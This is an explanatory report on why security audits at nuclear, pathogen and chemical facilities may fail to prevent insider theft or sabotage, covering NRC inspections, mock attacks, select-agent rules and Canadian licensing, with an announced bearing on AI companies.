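# Why security audits can fail to prevent insider incidents: evidence from nuclear, biological and chemical programmes, and what it means for AI companies

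## What is a security audit, and how could it stop an insider?

A security audit is a structured check of whether an organisation's security controls exist and work, done by someone who doesn't run those controls. A security control is any measure meant to prevent or reveal harm, such as a lock, a guard, an access log or a rule that nobody works alone. Auditors examine nuclear plants, weapons laboratories, pathogen laboratories and chemical sites. These are high-consequence institutions, meaning organisations that hold material, knowledge or systems whose misuse could kill many people. Trusted staff at audited sites have still stolen material and sabotaged equipment. AI developers now face the same problem, and six have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

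People use the word "audit" for several quite different activities, so whether an audit could have stopped a particular theft depends on what the auditor did.

### Auditing a locked store

Suppose a storeroom holds a few kilograms of dangerous material behind a steel door with two locks. Under a two-person rule, two staff members each hold one key, nobody may go in alone, and both sign a log when they enter and leave.

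The least an auditor can do is a compliance check, which establishes whether a required control is present and documented, for example whether a written rule exists and whether records carry two signatures. An inspection goes further by examining the control itself. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines inspection as examining an object and determining whether it conforms with detailed requirements or, on professional judgement, with general ones. At a store that needs two keys, for example, the inspector turns both keys and looks at the door's hinges.

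A performance test exercises the control, or tries to defeat it, to see whether it works. A tester might ask one keyholder to lend the second key "just for a minute", or carry a dummy container out under a coat while the partner is supposed to be watching. In a draft glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2020) says performance testing determines whether protective measures are in place as designed, are adequate to the threat, and meet the set requirements. Paperwork can help with the first and third of these, but it is not much use for judging whether the measures are adequate to the threat.

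Under the two-person rule, each member of the pair needs an unobstructed view of the other and of the material, and enough training to recognise a wrong procedure, according to the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (revised in 2020). The rule also stops working if the two become complacent, for example through long friendship, so managers should rotate the pairs. A log can show both signatures on every entry even when none of these conditions is met, and one person may be signing for both.

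An audit can draw on any or all of these activities. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far an organisation meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. The audit scope fixes which places, units, activities and dates the auditor will cover. The criteria and scope are settled before the auditor gathers evidence, and they strongly affect what the audit finds. If the criterion is that the store must have a two-person rule, an auditor who finds the rule will record conformity, even if staff ignore it on Friday afternoons.

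Who does the audit also matters. ISO distinguishes between internal audits, audits by an interested outsider such as a customer, and third-party audits, which include certification and regulatory audits. Hiring an outsider does not by itself make an audit independent. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who works on an organisation's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check, meaning the organisation is checking itself.

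An audit may lead to certification, a formal statement by an authorised third party that the store met a standard when it was examined. The statement covers only its declared scope, and ISO/IEC add that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Keeping a certificate valid takes repeated checks, because the first examination is weak evidence that the store still meets the standard a year later.

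### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person or AI system with authorised access to a site, its material or its computer systems. An insider incident is a theft, sabotage, leak or dangerous breach of rules by a malicious, coerced or careless insider.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study of past failures for managers of nuclear security, criticised the narrower definition that the IAEA then used. The IAEA defined an insider as "an adversary with authorized access", and an adversary as anyone performing or attempting a malicious act. This excluded anyone acting without malice, yet people who plausibly meant no harm have caused serious incidents. Bunn and Sagan's examples include an insider at the Ignalina nuclear power plant who allegedly put a virus into the control computers to draw attention to poor security and earn a reward, and a director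 of the CIA who handled highly classified information on a computer connected to the internet.

The 2020 revision of the guide moved malice out of the definition of an insider and into a separate term, "insider adversary". An insider is now someone with authorised access who "could commit, or facilitate" criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, while an insider adversary acts with awareness, intent and motivation. The IAEA lists coercion as a motivation, so the guide covers a blackmailed keyholder. It also covers an "unwitting insider", whom an adversary exploits without the person's knowledge, for example through a malicious link in an email. Carelessness with no adversary behind it still fits awkwardly. A technician who props the store open on a hot day falls under the definition only if the state decides that such acts harm nuclear security, which the wording permits.

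Other definitions cover the technician without requiring any such decision. The US Insider Threat Task Force's definition, as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as anyone who has been trusted and breaks that trust through conduct that could do harm. They say the same definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They also place insiders on several scales, including how deliberate the act is and how far an outside party directs or coerces it.

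The definition of the threat matters because it tends to set the scope of the audit. Bunn and Sagan complained that the malice-based wording encouraged organisations to concentrate on screening for loyalty and watching for ties to hostile groups. An auditor using the same definition would check the background files and might never ask about the propped door.

### Why insiders are harder to stop than intruders

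Most detection equipment is designed to detect an intruder breaking through a barrier, but an insider can walk through with a valid pass. The IAEA lists access, authority and knowledge as the insider's advantages, and any one of them may be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely visits the site could still use their authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order.

Insiders also have time. They can pick the weakest target and the best moment, tamper with one device, wait to see whether anyone notices, and continue months later. They can also steal material over time in amounts too small for the site's measurements to detect, which the IAEA calls protracted theft.

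Of these advantages, an insider's knowledge of the controls is probably the hardest for an auditor to deal with. In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where anyone going to a vault of weapons-grade material passed two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, chemical work on medical isotopes next door released enough radiation to set off the American monitor, so staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Bunn and Sagan point out that every insider therefore knew to plan a theft for a Thursday. An auditor who came on a Tuesday would have found both monitors working. Robert Hanssen, the FBI analyst who spied for Russia, even searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

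Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed, or helped to commit, every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took bulk material covertly and nobody knew it was missing, so they infer that insiders were responsible for those too. That inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. They also don't give the number of cases behind the claim, which would be much weaker evidence if it covered five thefts than if it covered fifty.

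The finding does show that a site defended only against intruders has no defence against the kind of theft investigators have been able to reconstruct. Selection bias probably doesn't explain this, because break-ins are easier to notice than insider thefts, so the known cases should, if anything, include too many outsiders. But the figure is the share of thefts that involved insiders, and the share of insiders who steal could still be tiny. The figure may also be high partly because fences and guards kept outsiders out. Nor does the finding compare audited sites with unaudited ones, so it cannot show whether audits help.

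The claim about sabotage is weaker, namely that disgruntled workers were behind "many" of the known incidents. Bunn and Sagan cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that counted 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders.

### Three routes from an audit to fewer incidents

A security audit can reduce insider incidents only indirectly, by getting weak controls fixed, deterring staff, or revealing losses.

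The most familiar way for an audit to stop an insider is by getting a weakness fixed. For example, the auditor finds that one keyholder signs for both keyholders, and managers change the procedure so that nobody can be alone in the store. Four conditions have to be met for this to work: the weakness has to be within the audit's scope, the auditor's method has to be able to reveal it, someone with authority and money has to fix it, and the fix has to obstruct the insider who eventually tries. The IAEA also says that after an upgrade the site should repeat the evaluation until the measures meet the criteria, a step that is easy to skip. If each of the four conditions were met 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a good auditor alone may not achieve much.

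An audit can deter an insider even if it finds no weakness. A keyholder who expects the auditors to notice a theft may decide against it, but only if he knows about the audit, believes it would reveal the theft, and cares about being caught. The IAEA assumes that an insider unwilling to use violence would probably give up if the chance of identification were high. It usually says only that access rules, tracking systems and the threat of prosecution "may" or "might" deter insiders, and whether real audits deter anyone is an empirical question. Audits can't deter a careless technician, who never decides to do harm, or a keyholder whose family is being held hostage, because the threat to them is worse than being caught. If staff can predict when an audit will happen, it may deter theft only on the day of the visit.

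Discovery means finding a theft after it has happened. The auditor counts the material in the store and compares it with the books, and any gap, known as an inventory difference, may be a sign of theft. This comes too late to prevent the first loss, but it can cut short a series of small ones. The IAEA notes that a site has to detect a protracted theft before the thief has accumulated the target quantity. To do that, the counts must be frequent and precise enough, the thief must not control the records, and somebody must investigate the gap instead of writing it off. Discovery failed in the cases where thefts of bulk material went unnoticed. It is also of little use against the theft of information, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

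An audit can even increase the risk of theft, because a report that lists the store's weak points would be very useful to a thief. The IAEA advises sites to protect information about vulnerabilities closely and to divide it up so that no insider can collect it all.

### How an audit can fail

When an insider incident follows an audit, the weakness that the insider used falls into one of four classes.

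| What happened | At the locked store | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope: the auditor did not look | The audit covers the store, and the thief takes material from the trolley on its way to the laboratory | The terms of the audit |
| Missed: the auditor looked and did not see | The auditor reads a log full of paired signatures, and one keyholder has been signing for both | The auditor's methods and access |
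| Unrepaired: the auditor saw, and nobody fixed it | The auditor reports a broken second lock, and a year later it is still broken | Whoever holds the budget or can close the store |
| No reasonable audit could have found it | The lock has a flaw that nobody, its maker included, knew about | Controls other than audits |

The last class is included for fairness. ISO states that audit evidence should generally be based on samples, because an audit has limited time and resources. Suppose the store's log holds 1,000 entries, five of them false, and the auditor checks 50 at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the false entries is about 77 per cent. Even if it includes one, the auditor might not recognise it as false.

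Calling an incident unforeseeable can also become an excuse. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers to work together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. No auditor could have predicted that kidnapping, but anyone could have foreseen that a two-person rule fails if both people are coerced. Bunn and Sagan cite an examination of major crimes which concluded that such coercion often succeeds. Two insiders might also collude, and conspiracies of insiders made up roughly 10 per cent of the crimes in one database they cite. If nobody had asked an auditor to consider two compromised managers, the weakness was out of scope rather than unforeseeable.

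Classifying a weakness therefore depends on what a competent auditor with the same time, access and knowledge would have found beforehand, which is harder to establish than what an investigator found afterwards. One incident can involve several weaknesses in different classes, such as a broken lock that the auditor reported and a false log that the auditor believed. Sites have good reason to keep audit reports secret, so classifying a case often means relying on what a later investigation made public.

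## How are nuclear facilities audited for insider threats?

Audits are easiest to follow at commercial reactors in the United States, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes many of its inspection procedures, though few details of its findings. The company that runs a plant, known as the licensee, writes the security plan, employs the guards and screens the staff. NRC inspectors check samples of that work.

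### The threat a reactor must defeat

Security at every US plant starts from a design basis threat, the official description of the adversary the site must be able to defeat. Power reactors must prevent radiological sabotage, meaning damage to the core or the spent fuel that could release radiation. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle highly enriched uranium and must also defend against theft, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025.

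The published regulation lists an armed assault, possibly with active or passive help from an insider, and separately "an internal threat". It gives no numbers, and the NRC restricts access to the guidance on how to apply it, so the public can't check what insider capabilities the plants have to plan for.

The licensee writes a security plan to defend against this threat, and the NRC approves it. Much of the planning concerns target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the core or the spent fuel. Perimeter fences don't protect a target set from a technician who can reach everything in it during an ordinary shift.

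### Screening and watching the staff

Before the technician may enter sensitive areas without an escort, the access authorisation rules require the licensee to check her identity, work history, credit and criminal record, and to arrange a psychological assessment. The fitness-for-duty rules also require drug and alcohol tests, some of them random, and limit her working hours. Once she has her pass, the licensee must keep her in a behavioural observation programme. According to NRC inspection guidance, the programme is meant to recognise behaviour that could harm public health or security if not addressed.

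The NRC requires the insider mitigation programme to draw on access authorisation, fitness for duty, cybersecurity and physical protection. The programme aims to minimise an insider's potential to weaken, directly or indirectly, the plant's ability to prevent core damage or sabotage of spent fuel, according to a notice in Justia's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission September 8, 2022* (2022). The NRC (2026) reports that licensees later extended the programme to people who work with cybersecurity assets.

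The licensee must also audit its own access authorisation programme every 24 months, and those of its contractors and vendors every 12 months. These are first-party checks, even when the auditor comes from another department.

Licensees test the drug-testing laboratory's accuracy by sending it specimens whose contents they already know, disguised as ordinary ones. A comparable test of behavioural observation might have a volunteer act erratically for a week to see whether any supervisor reports it. The NRC's published descriptions of its inspections do not include any such test.

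### What the inspectors look at

Until mid-2026, the NRC's routine security inspections followed 11 procedures and took about 287 hours a year at a typical plant. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's executive director to the commissioners, gives the breakdown. Mock attacks took 131 hours a year. The two screening programmes, access authorisation and fitness for duty, were each inspected for 24 hours once every three years, or 16 hours a year together. Access control, which protects against both insiders and armed intruders, took another 28 hours a year. Hours are a crude measure, since a mock attack needs a whole team on site, but inspectors spent far more time on defences against armed intruders than on the screening of insiders.

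The NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, budgets 161 hours a year for its four main procedures, about 44 per cent less than before. Resident inspectors, who are based at the plant, spend 16 to 24 of those hours watching guards work and checking equipment. Under the NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), they can watch searches of people and vehicles, follow a patrol, sit in the alarm station, or check that the gun ports open. Inspectors learn more about a search by watching it than by reading the search log, but they agree beforehand with the search officer where to stand, so they see only how the officer searches when an inspector is watching.

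Regional inspectors have 64 hours a year for everything else, including the screening programmes. Under King's proposal, they would take at least four samples a year from a list of eight areas, so they could go a year without examining either access authorisation or fitness for duty. The NRC still requires inspectors to review both at every site, but King conceded that they might no longer inspect some areas at regular intervals.

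Even under the older programme, inspections were designed to cover "only small samples of licensee activities in any particular area", according to the NRC's *Security Inspection Program for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026). The NRC reports that in 2025 inspectors completed the access authorisation and fitness-for-duty procedures 12 times each, finding two problems under the first and one under the second. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants.

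Total findings, including those at the fuel factories, fell by 48 per cent from 2024 to 2025, to 64. Inspections fell by only 10 per cent, partly because of a government shutdown, so fewer visits can't explain most of the drop. But from June 2025 inspectors took only the minimum number of samples on each visit unless a plant was performing poorly, and the NRC cites its changed approach to inspection as one reason for the decline. Some of the decline may reflect improvement at the plants, but nobody can tell how much from the published totals.

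### Mock attacks

The NRC has staged mock attacks, called force-on-force inspections, since 1991. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, it began staging them every three years instead of every eight (American Nuclear Society, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

In 2025, an NRC mock-attack inspection took two separate weeks on site. In the planning week, inspectors toured the plant, read its defensive strategy and used a model of the site to play through attacks. They then worked with advisers from US Special Operations Command to write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, and gave these to a mock adversary force. Over the next two weeks, the attackers rehearsed, and the licensee could object that a scenario was unrealistic or exceeded the design basis threat. In the exercise week, the attackers fought the plant's guards with laser equipment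 and blank-firing weapons while a second guard force handled the plant's actual security.

The plant therefore knew roughly when the attack would come. A safe exercise with armed guards probably can't be a complete surprise, but a real attacker with an insider's help would choose the night when security was weakest. The industry also manages the two teams of mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, runs one, and the operators Entergy and NextEra run the other, with NRC inspectors and military advisers supervising.

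The NRC told its commissioners in 2026 that these exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are not readily observable in security plans, even at plants that have been inspected many times. In 2025 the defence was effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two.

Mock attacks test one part of the insider problem, which is whether guards can defeat attackers who know a good deal about them. The attackers work from scenarios based on site tours and the plant's own written strategy, the sort of information an insider could leak. But the exercise can't show whether anyone would notice such a leak. It also gives little evidence of whether the plant could stop a technician from disabling a pump she has permission to touch.

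### Findings and penalties

Inspectors grade problems at power plants by colour, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. The licensee must correct a green finding, after which the NRC takes no further action. More serious findings lead to extra inspections and, in the most extreme cases, an order to shut the plant. The NRC can also issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke a licence. Two of the 64 findings in 2025 led to escalated enforcement.

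The NRC defines a mock attack exercise as ineffective if the attackers "destroy" or compromise every item in the chosen target set. All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to green findings, the mildest grade available. The NRC defends this grading by saying that simulations and time-outs can distort the result. That is a fair reason not to treat a lost exercise as proof that the plant would lose a real attack, but the distortion could favour either side.

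The public learns very little about these audits. The NRC's website shows that a security finding exists and whether it is green, the lowest severity, or worse. Everything worse appears in blue, so a reader can't distinguish white from red. Withholding the details protects the plants, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the same weakness keeps coming back.

### Changes since May 2025

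In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The commissioners approved most of King's proposals in April 2026, including the shorter inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) argues that inspectors should assess a plant's overall security activities instead of working through a list of separate requirements. This could improve audits for insider threats, because the insider mitigation programme depends on several departments passing information to each other. However, inspectors would need to follow a case across those departments, and they now have fewer hours to do it.

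Inspectors used to check every three years how a power plant accounts for its nuclear material. Under the new approach, they will do so only when certain conditions arise. King justified the change by saying that plants' records over the previous ten years no longer resembled the events that had led to the checks. The fuel in a commercial reactor is also much less useful to a bomb-maker than the material at the two fuel factories, whose oversight is separate.

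Mock attacks change more. A licensee may now write the scenario, subject to NRC approval, using targets and attack routes that the NRC has chosen. Losing an exercise no longer counts as a finding. King argued that the old verdicts had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning, though he warned that the change could look like reduced accountability. His staff wanted the NRC to run two exercises per inspection. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the commissioners chose one, plus an inspection of an exercise run by the licensee. After the cycle that ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe a single exercise run by the licensee.

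The NRC's move to observing licensees' own exercises is probably the change that matters most for the independence of the audit. The NRC lists three protections against conflicts of interest: a separate adversary force, standardised equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes. None of them applies when it observes a licensee's own exercise. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028, which may include replacements for these protections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises the decision as the end of an independent programme that Congress had mandated. Federal law still requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include such exercises at least every three years, and lawyers could argue about whether observing a licensee's own exercise meets that requirement.

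Most of the public criticism has been about terrorist attacks. The changes that bear most on insiders are in a rule that the NRC (2026) proposed in June. It would:

- lengthen the interval between audits of access authorisation from 24 to 36 months for licensees, and from 12 to 24 months for contractors and vendors;
- end the yearly supervisor's review for anyone whose supervisor sees them often enough to form an informed opinion;
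- end repeat credit checks, which the NRC considers less useful than criminal-record updates and behavioural observation;
- reduce random drug testing for most staff, and stop licensees' yearly audits of laboratories that a federal department already certifies;
- relax some reliability requirements at plants that can show that no attacker could achieve the loss of a target set.

Some of this is sensible, because a foreman who works beside a technician every day learns little by filling in a form about her each January. But the form makes him put his judgement in writing, and without it an auditor has less evidence that he assessed her at all. The rule would also remove the fixed minimum of ten armed responders per site, a protection against intruders. The NRC estimates that the rule would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with over 99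 per cent going to the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) describes saving owners money as the rule's clear objective.

The security rule seems not to have become final by late October 2026. That month, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order was a rule on licensing new designs.

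### Weapons sites and international missions

The US Department of Energy owns the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons, and contractors run most of them. Staff with access to weapons or substantial amounts of bomb material must belong to the department's human reliability programme. Each year a supervisor, a doctor, a manager and a personnel security official review every member, and the medical assessment includes a psychological evaluation. Members also take random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who is worried about a member can remove them from sensitive work immediately. The programme is considerably more intrusive than the checks on staff at commercial reactors.

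The contractor assesses itself, the department's local office surveys the contractor, and the Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is separate from the offices that manage the sites, inspects both. That office also runs mock attacks and gives very little notice of some of its performance tests. Its inspectors can also test measures aimed at insiders, for instance by having someone carry test material through an exit monitor or by calling for an unscheduled count of a vault's contents.

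Sites help design even the mock attacks used to test them. According to the NRC, assessors pick a scenario from a catalogue that the site's vulnerability team has written and a federal official on site has approved. This makes tests easier to compare, but anyone who has seen the catalogue can prepare. At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, guards once saw scenarios before a test.

Other countries have their own regulators, and no international body can order an inspection of their security. The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service runs advisory missions, but only at a state's invitation. A team of experts from other countries reviews the state's laws and regulations, visits one or more sites, interviews staff, and compares what it finds with international agreements and IAEA guidance. These missions are separate from the IAEA's safeguards inspections, which check that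 a government isn't diverting material to weapons. The team's report goes to the government, which normally keeps it confidential, although a few states have published theirs.

The experts can draw on the IAEA's guide to insider threats, which was revised in 2020. *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, by Camp and Williams, explains the guide's two categories of measures using the 2008 edition. Preventive measures keep possible insiders out or remove them, for example by assessing trustworthiness. Protective measures detect, delay and respond to a malicious act. Camp and Williams, who work at a US weapons laboratory, also complain that nuclear security, unlike nuclear safety, has no forum for sharing incidents. Visiting experts may therefore not know about past incidents that would help them decide what to look for.

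| | US commercial reactors | US weapons sites | IAEA advisory missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | The licensee, then the NRC | The contractor, the local federal office, then the Office of Enterprise Assessments | Experts from other countries, at the state's invitation |
| Who pays | Licensees, through fees to the NRC | The federal government | The IAEA, the host state or both |
| Notice | Resident inspectors are on site; mock attacks come with weeks of notice | Usually scheduled; some tests with little notice | Months, since the state arranges the visit |
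| Tested, not just read | Guards, alarms, searches, drug laboratories | Guards, alarms, exit monitors, some material controls | Little; mainly review, interviews and observation |
| Mainly against insiders | Access authorisation, fitness for duty, behavioural observation | Human reliability programme, two-person rules, material accounting | Review of trustworthiness checks and access rules |
| Mainly against armed intruders | Barriers, armed responders, mock attacks | Barriers, armed responders, mock attacks | Review of barriers and response plans |
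| Published | Totals, and whether a finding is green or worse | Very little | Usually nothing, unless the state chooses |
| After a failure | Correction, extra inspections, fines, orders | Correction plan, lower fee, possible loss of the contract | Recommendations; a follow-up visit if the state asks |

### Does the assumed insider act alone?

Bunn and Sagan found that many nuclear security systems plan for only one insider. They cite a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most respondents considered a single insider a highly credible threat. None gave that rating to several insiders acting together, and only a few thought such a conspiracy was "somewhat credible".

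The experts may have been reporting what their national rules already assumed. Camp and Williams describe a study of 23 attempted and successful high-value heists outside the nuclear industry, in which collusion between several insiders, willing or not, was "not uncommon". The most common kind of inside help came from people the thieves had coerced. Jewel thefts and bank robberies are an imperfect guide to nuclear plants, where staff go through much stricter screening, and 23 cases is a small sample. Still, the experts look overconfident, given the zero in the survey's top category.

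Assuming that an insider acts alone is convenient, because a planner who allows for two conspirators must explain why they haven't allowed for three, or for the head of the guard force being one of them. Under this assumption, a vault that needs two keyholders can pass its audit. If the keyholders might be working together, the site needs another control, such as a separate department that counts the material and keeps the records.

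## How are biological and chemical facilities audited for insider threats?

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, concentrates on who may handle the material and whether the laboratory's records are in order. It doesn't stage mock attacks. High-risk chemical plants also had a federal security regulator until Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023.

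### Who may work with a select agent

The US government regulates the possession of certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents, because they could cause severe harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, oversees those that threaten animals or plants. In 2024, 230 organisations were registered with the two agencies; 36 per cent were academic and 17 per cent commercial.

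A university that wants to study the bacterium that causes plague must first register, listing the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It must amend the registration before a new postdoc can start. A registration lasts three years at most. The university must also write a security plan for the site and appoint a responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance.

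The FBI then runs a security risk assessment on each person. It takes fingerprints and searches government databases for anything that legally bars access, such as a serious criminal conviction, a commitment to a mental institution or involvement with a terrorist group. In 2024 there were 8,902 active assessments, and the programme denied access to 18 people. The FBI checks existing records, so a scientist will pass if only her colleagues know that something is wrong.

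The rules for the most dangerous agents partly address this. A 2010 executive order by President Obama, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required security to match each agent's risk of misuse, theft, loss and accidental release. Regulators then created the Tier 1 category, which includes plague, anthrax and Ebola. In 2024, 52 per cent of registered organisations were registered for Tier 1 agents. These organisations must assess each person's suitability before granting access, monitor it afterwards, and have a procedure for staff to report worrying changes in themselves or their colleagues. They must also brief staff on insider threats every year.

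The regulations largely let each site decide what its suitability assessment includes. One university might require a psychological evaluation, while another might phone two referees. The NRC's screening rules for reactor staff are more specific. An inspector at a pathogen laboratory can check that the site followed its own procedure, but has much less basis for judging whether the procedure is adequate.

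### Records, inspections and reports

For each agent in long-term storage, the laboratory must record how many vials it has, where they are, who took one out, why, and when it came back. It must also log everyone who enters the area. A complete count is required only when a collection moves, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. A laboratory with a stable staff could therefore go years without one. Even an accurate count can miss a theft, because a thief can take a trace of the agent, grow a new culture from it, and leave every vial in the freezer.

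The responsible official must have every laboratory inspected once a year, as a first-party check, and correct any deficiencies. The site must also run a drill or exercise of its security plan at least once a year, but it chooses the scenario, so a university can meet the requirement without ever rehearsing a theft by one of its own professors.

Government inspectors visit before granting a registration and periodically afterwards, and the law allows them to arrive unannounced. They tour the laboratories, interview staff and check records. CDC and APHIS carried out 196 inspections in 2024, a little less than one per registered organisation, and conducted 53 of them jointly.

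The newest figures, for 2025, count inspection reports instead of inspections. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports that year, seven of them for visits in 2024, and 12 more were pending at the end of December. If each visit produces one report, inspectors made about 169 visits in 2025, down 14 per cent. A lapse in government funding limited their work for 43 days, or 12 per cent of the year, which could account for most of the fall.

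After a visit, officials decide which observations break the regulations and how serious they are. They aim to send the final report within 30 business days, and did so 88 per cent of the time in 2025. If they find an immediate threat to health or security, or a need for systemic improvement, they can demand urgent action within ten business days. They did so twice in 2025. The annual summary of these reports is about how quickly they are sent. It doesn't break down the findings by subject, so it doesn't show how many of them related to insiders.

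A laboratory must tell the government immediately if it discovers a theft, loss or release. Releases include accidents such as a worker's exposure to an agent. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that laws passed in 2002 require the government to send Congress the totals every year. In 2024 laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. None of the releases caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. The laboratory recovered the missing agent in one of the nine losses, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping.

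No laboratory reported a theft, but thefts could have gone unnoticed or unreported. Nothing had left the building in the eight cases of paperwork error. However, these errors show that some registered laboratories had incorrect records until somebody checked, and the same sort of error could conceal a theft. Insiders have caused serious incidents at inspected laboratories before. The programme also shared 14 security-related matters with the FBI in 2024 but did not publish what they were.

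### New US rules on risky research

Since May 2025, federal policy has focused on which experiments should happen. An executive order that month led to a government-wide policy, which the White House science office approved in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the main changes. The government will no longer fund certain research abroad or "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which enhances a biological agent in ways the policy treats as too hazardous. Everyone involved in a project must review it and attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories before money or work can proceed. An independent third-party body will review potentially dangerous research.

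The policy replaces the 2024 rules on risky research. Those rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas reviewers must now consider the possible consequences of the work (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This closes a gap, because modification can make an unlisted microbe dangerous. The science office will also convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*). The select agent regulations, which have their own list and checks on staff, still apply alongside the policy.

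Cancelling a dangerous experiment removes something an insider might steal, but the attestations concern the project, and a malicious scientist can work on an acceptable one. There is also good evidence that attestations are weak on their own. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared security regimes in several US industries. For years, American health-care organisations mostly assessed their own protection of patient records. When the government began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Audits of defence contractors in 2019 found similar failures, including missing multifactor authentication at firms that had attested to their own compliance. The new policy includes audits, and its value will depend heavily on how often they take place.

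### Canada's licences and clearances

Canada regulates a much wider range of microbes. With some exceptions, the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) requires a licence from the health minister to knowingly possess, produce, store, transfer or import a human pathogen of moderate risk or above. The Act also applies to the government's own laboratories. It sorts pathogens into risk groups. Group 4 pathogens are likely to cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no effective treatment.

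The Act's regulations (Government of Canada, 2015) require each licence to have a qualified biological safety officer, whose duties include arranging periodic internal inspections. The Public Health Agency of Canada issues the licences and also inspects facilities itself, more often where the risk is higher.

The Act requires a security clearance only for staff with access to "security sensitive biological agents", a shorter list of pathogens and toxins that could be used as weapons. The federal police and CSIS, Canada's intelligence service, run the checks for the public health agency, according to CMPT's *HPTA*, guidance from a body that tests laboratories' proficiency. This clearance is separate from the government's general clearance for its employees, so a scientist at a federal laboratory may need both. A visitor without the pathogen clearance may enter the restricted area only if a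 cleared person accompanies and supervises them.

The Public Health Agency of Canada (PHAC) reported 986 licences in March 2019, of which 916 were for Risk Group 2, the lowest group that requires a licence. Only 439 people held an active pathogen clearance, so most licensed laboratories depended on whatever checks they ran themselves.

A licence holder who suspects that a pathogen has gone missing must inform the minister without delay and try to find it. Staff who suspect a loss must tell the licence holder. Prosecutors can't normally use such a report against the person who made it, unless that person knew the report was false or showed reckless disregard for others' safety. This rule is sensible for insider incidents because it gives a technician who has mislaid a vial less reason to conceal the loss.

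A licence is needed only for activities that involve a physical pathogen or toxin, including synthetic forms, so a scientist doesn't need one to send unpublished data abroad. In 2026 Parliament amended the Act's preamble to recognise that preventing the theft of sensitive information also helps to protect the public, but a preamble doesn't create duties by itself.

### The American chemical standards, 2007 to 2023

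Dangerous chemicals are much more common than dangerous pathogens. In 2023 about 45,000 US facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Department of Homeland Security regulated security at about 3,200 of these facilities, or 7 per cent, under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, created in 2007.

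A plant that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical, such as chlorine, had to report it. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then judged how much harm an attack or theft could do. It placed high-risk plants in one of four tiers and expected stronger security measures in the higher-risk tiers.

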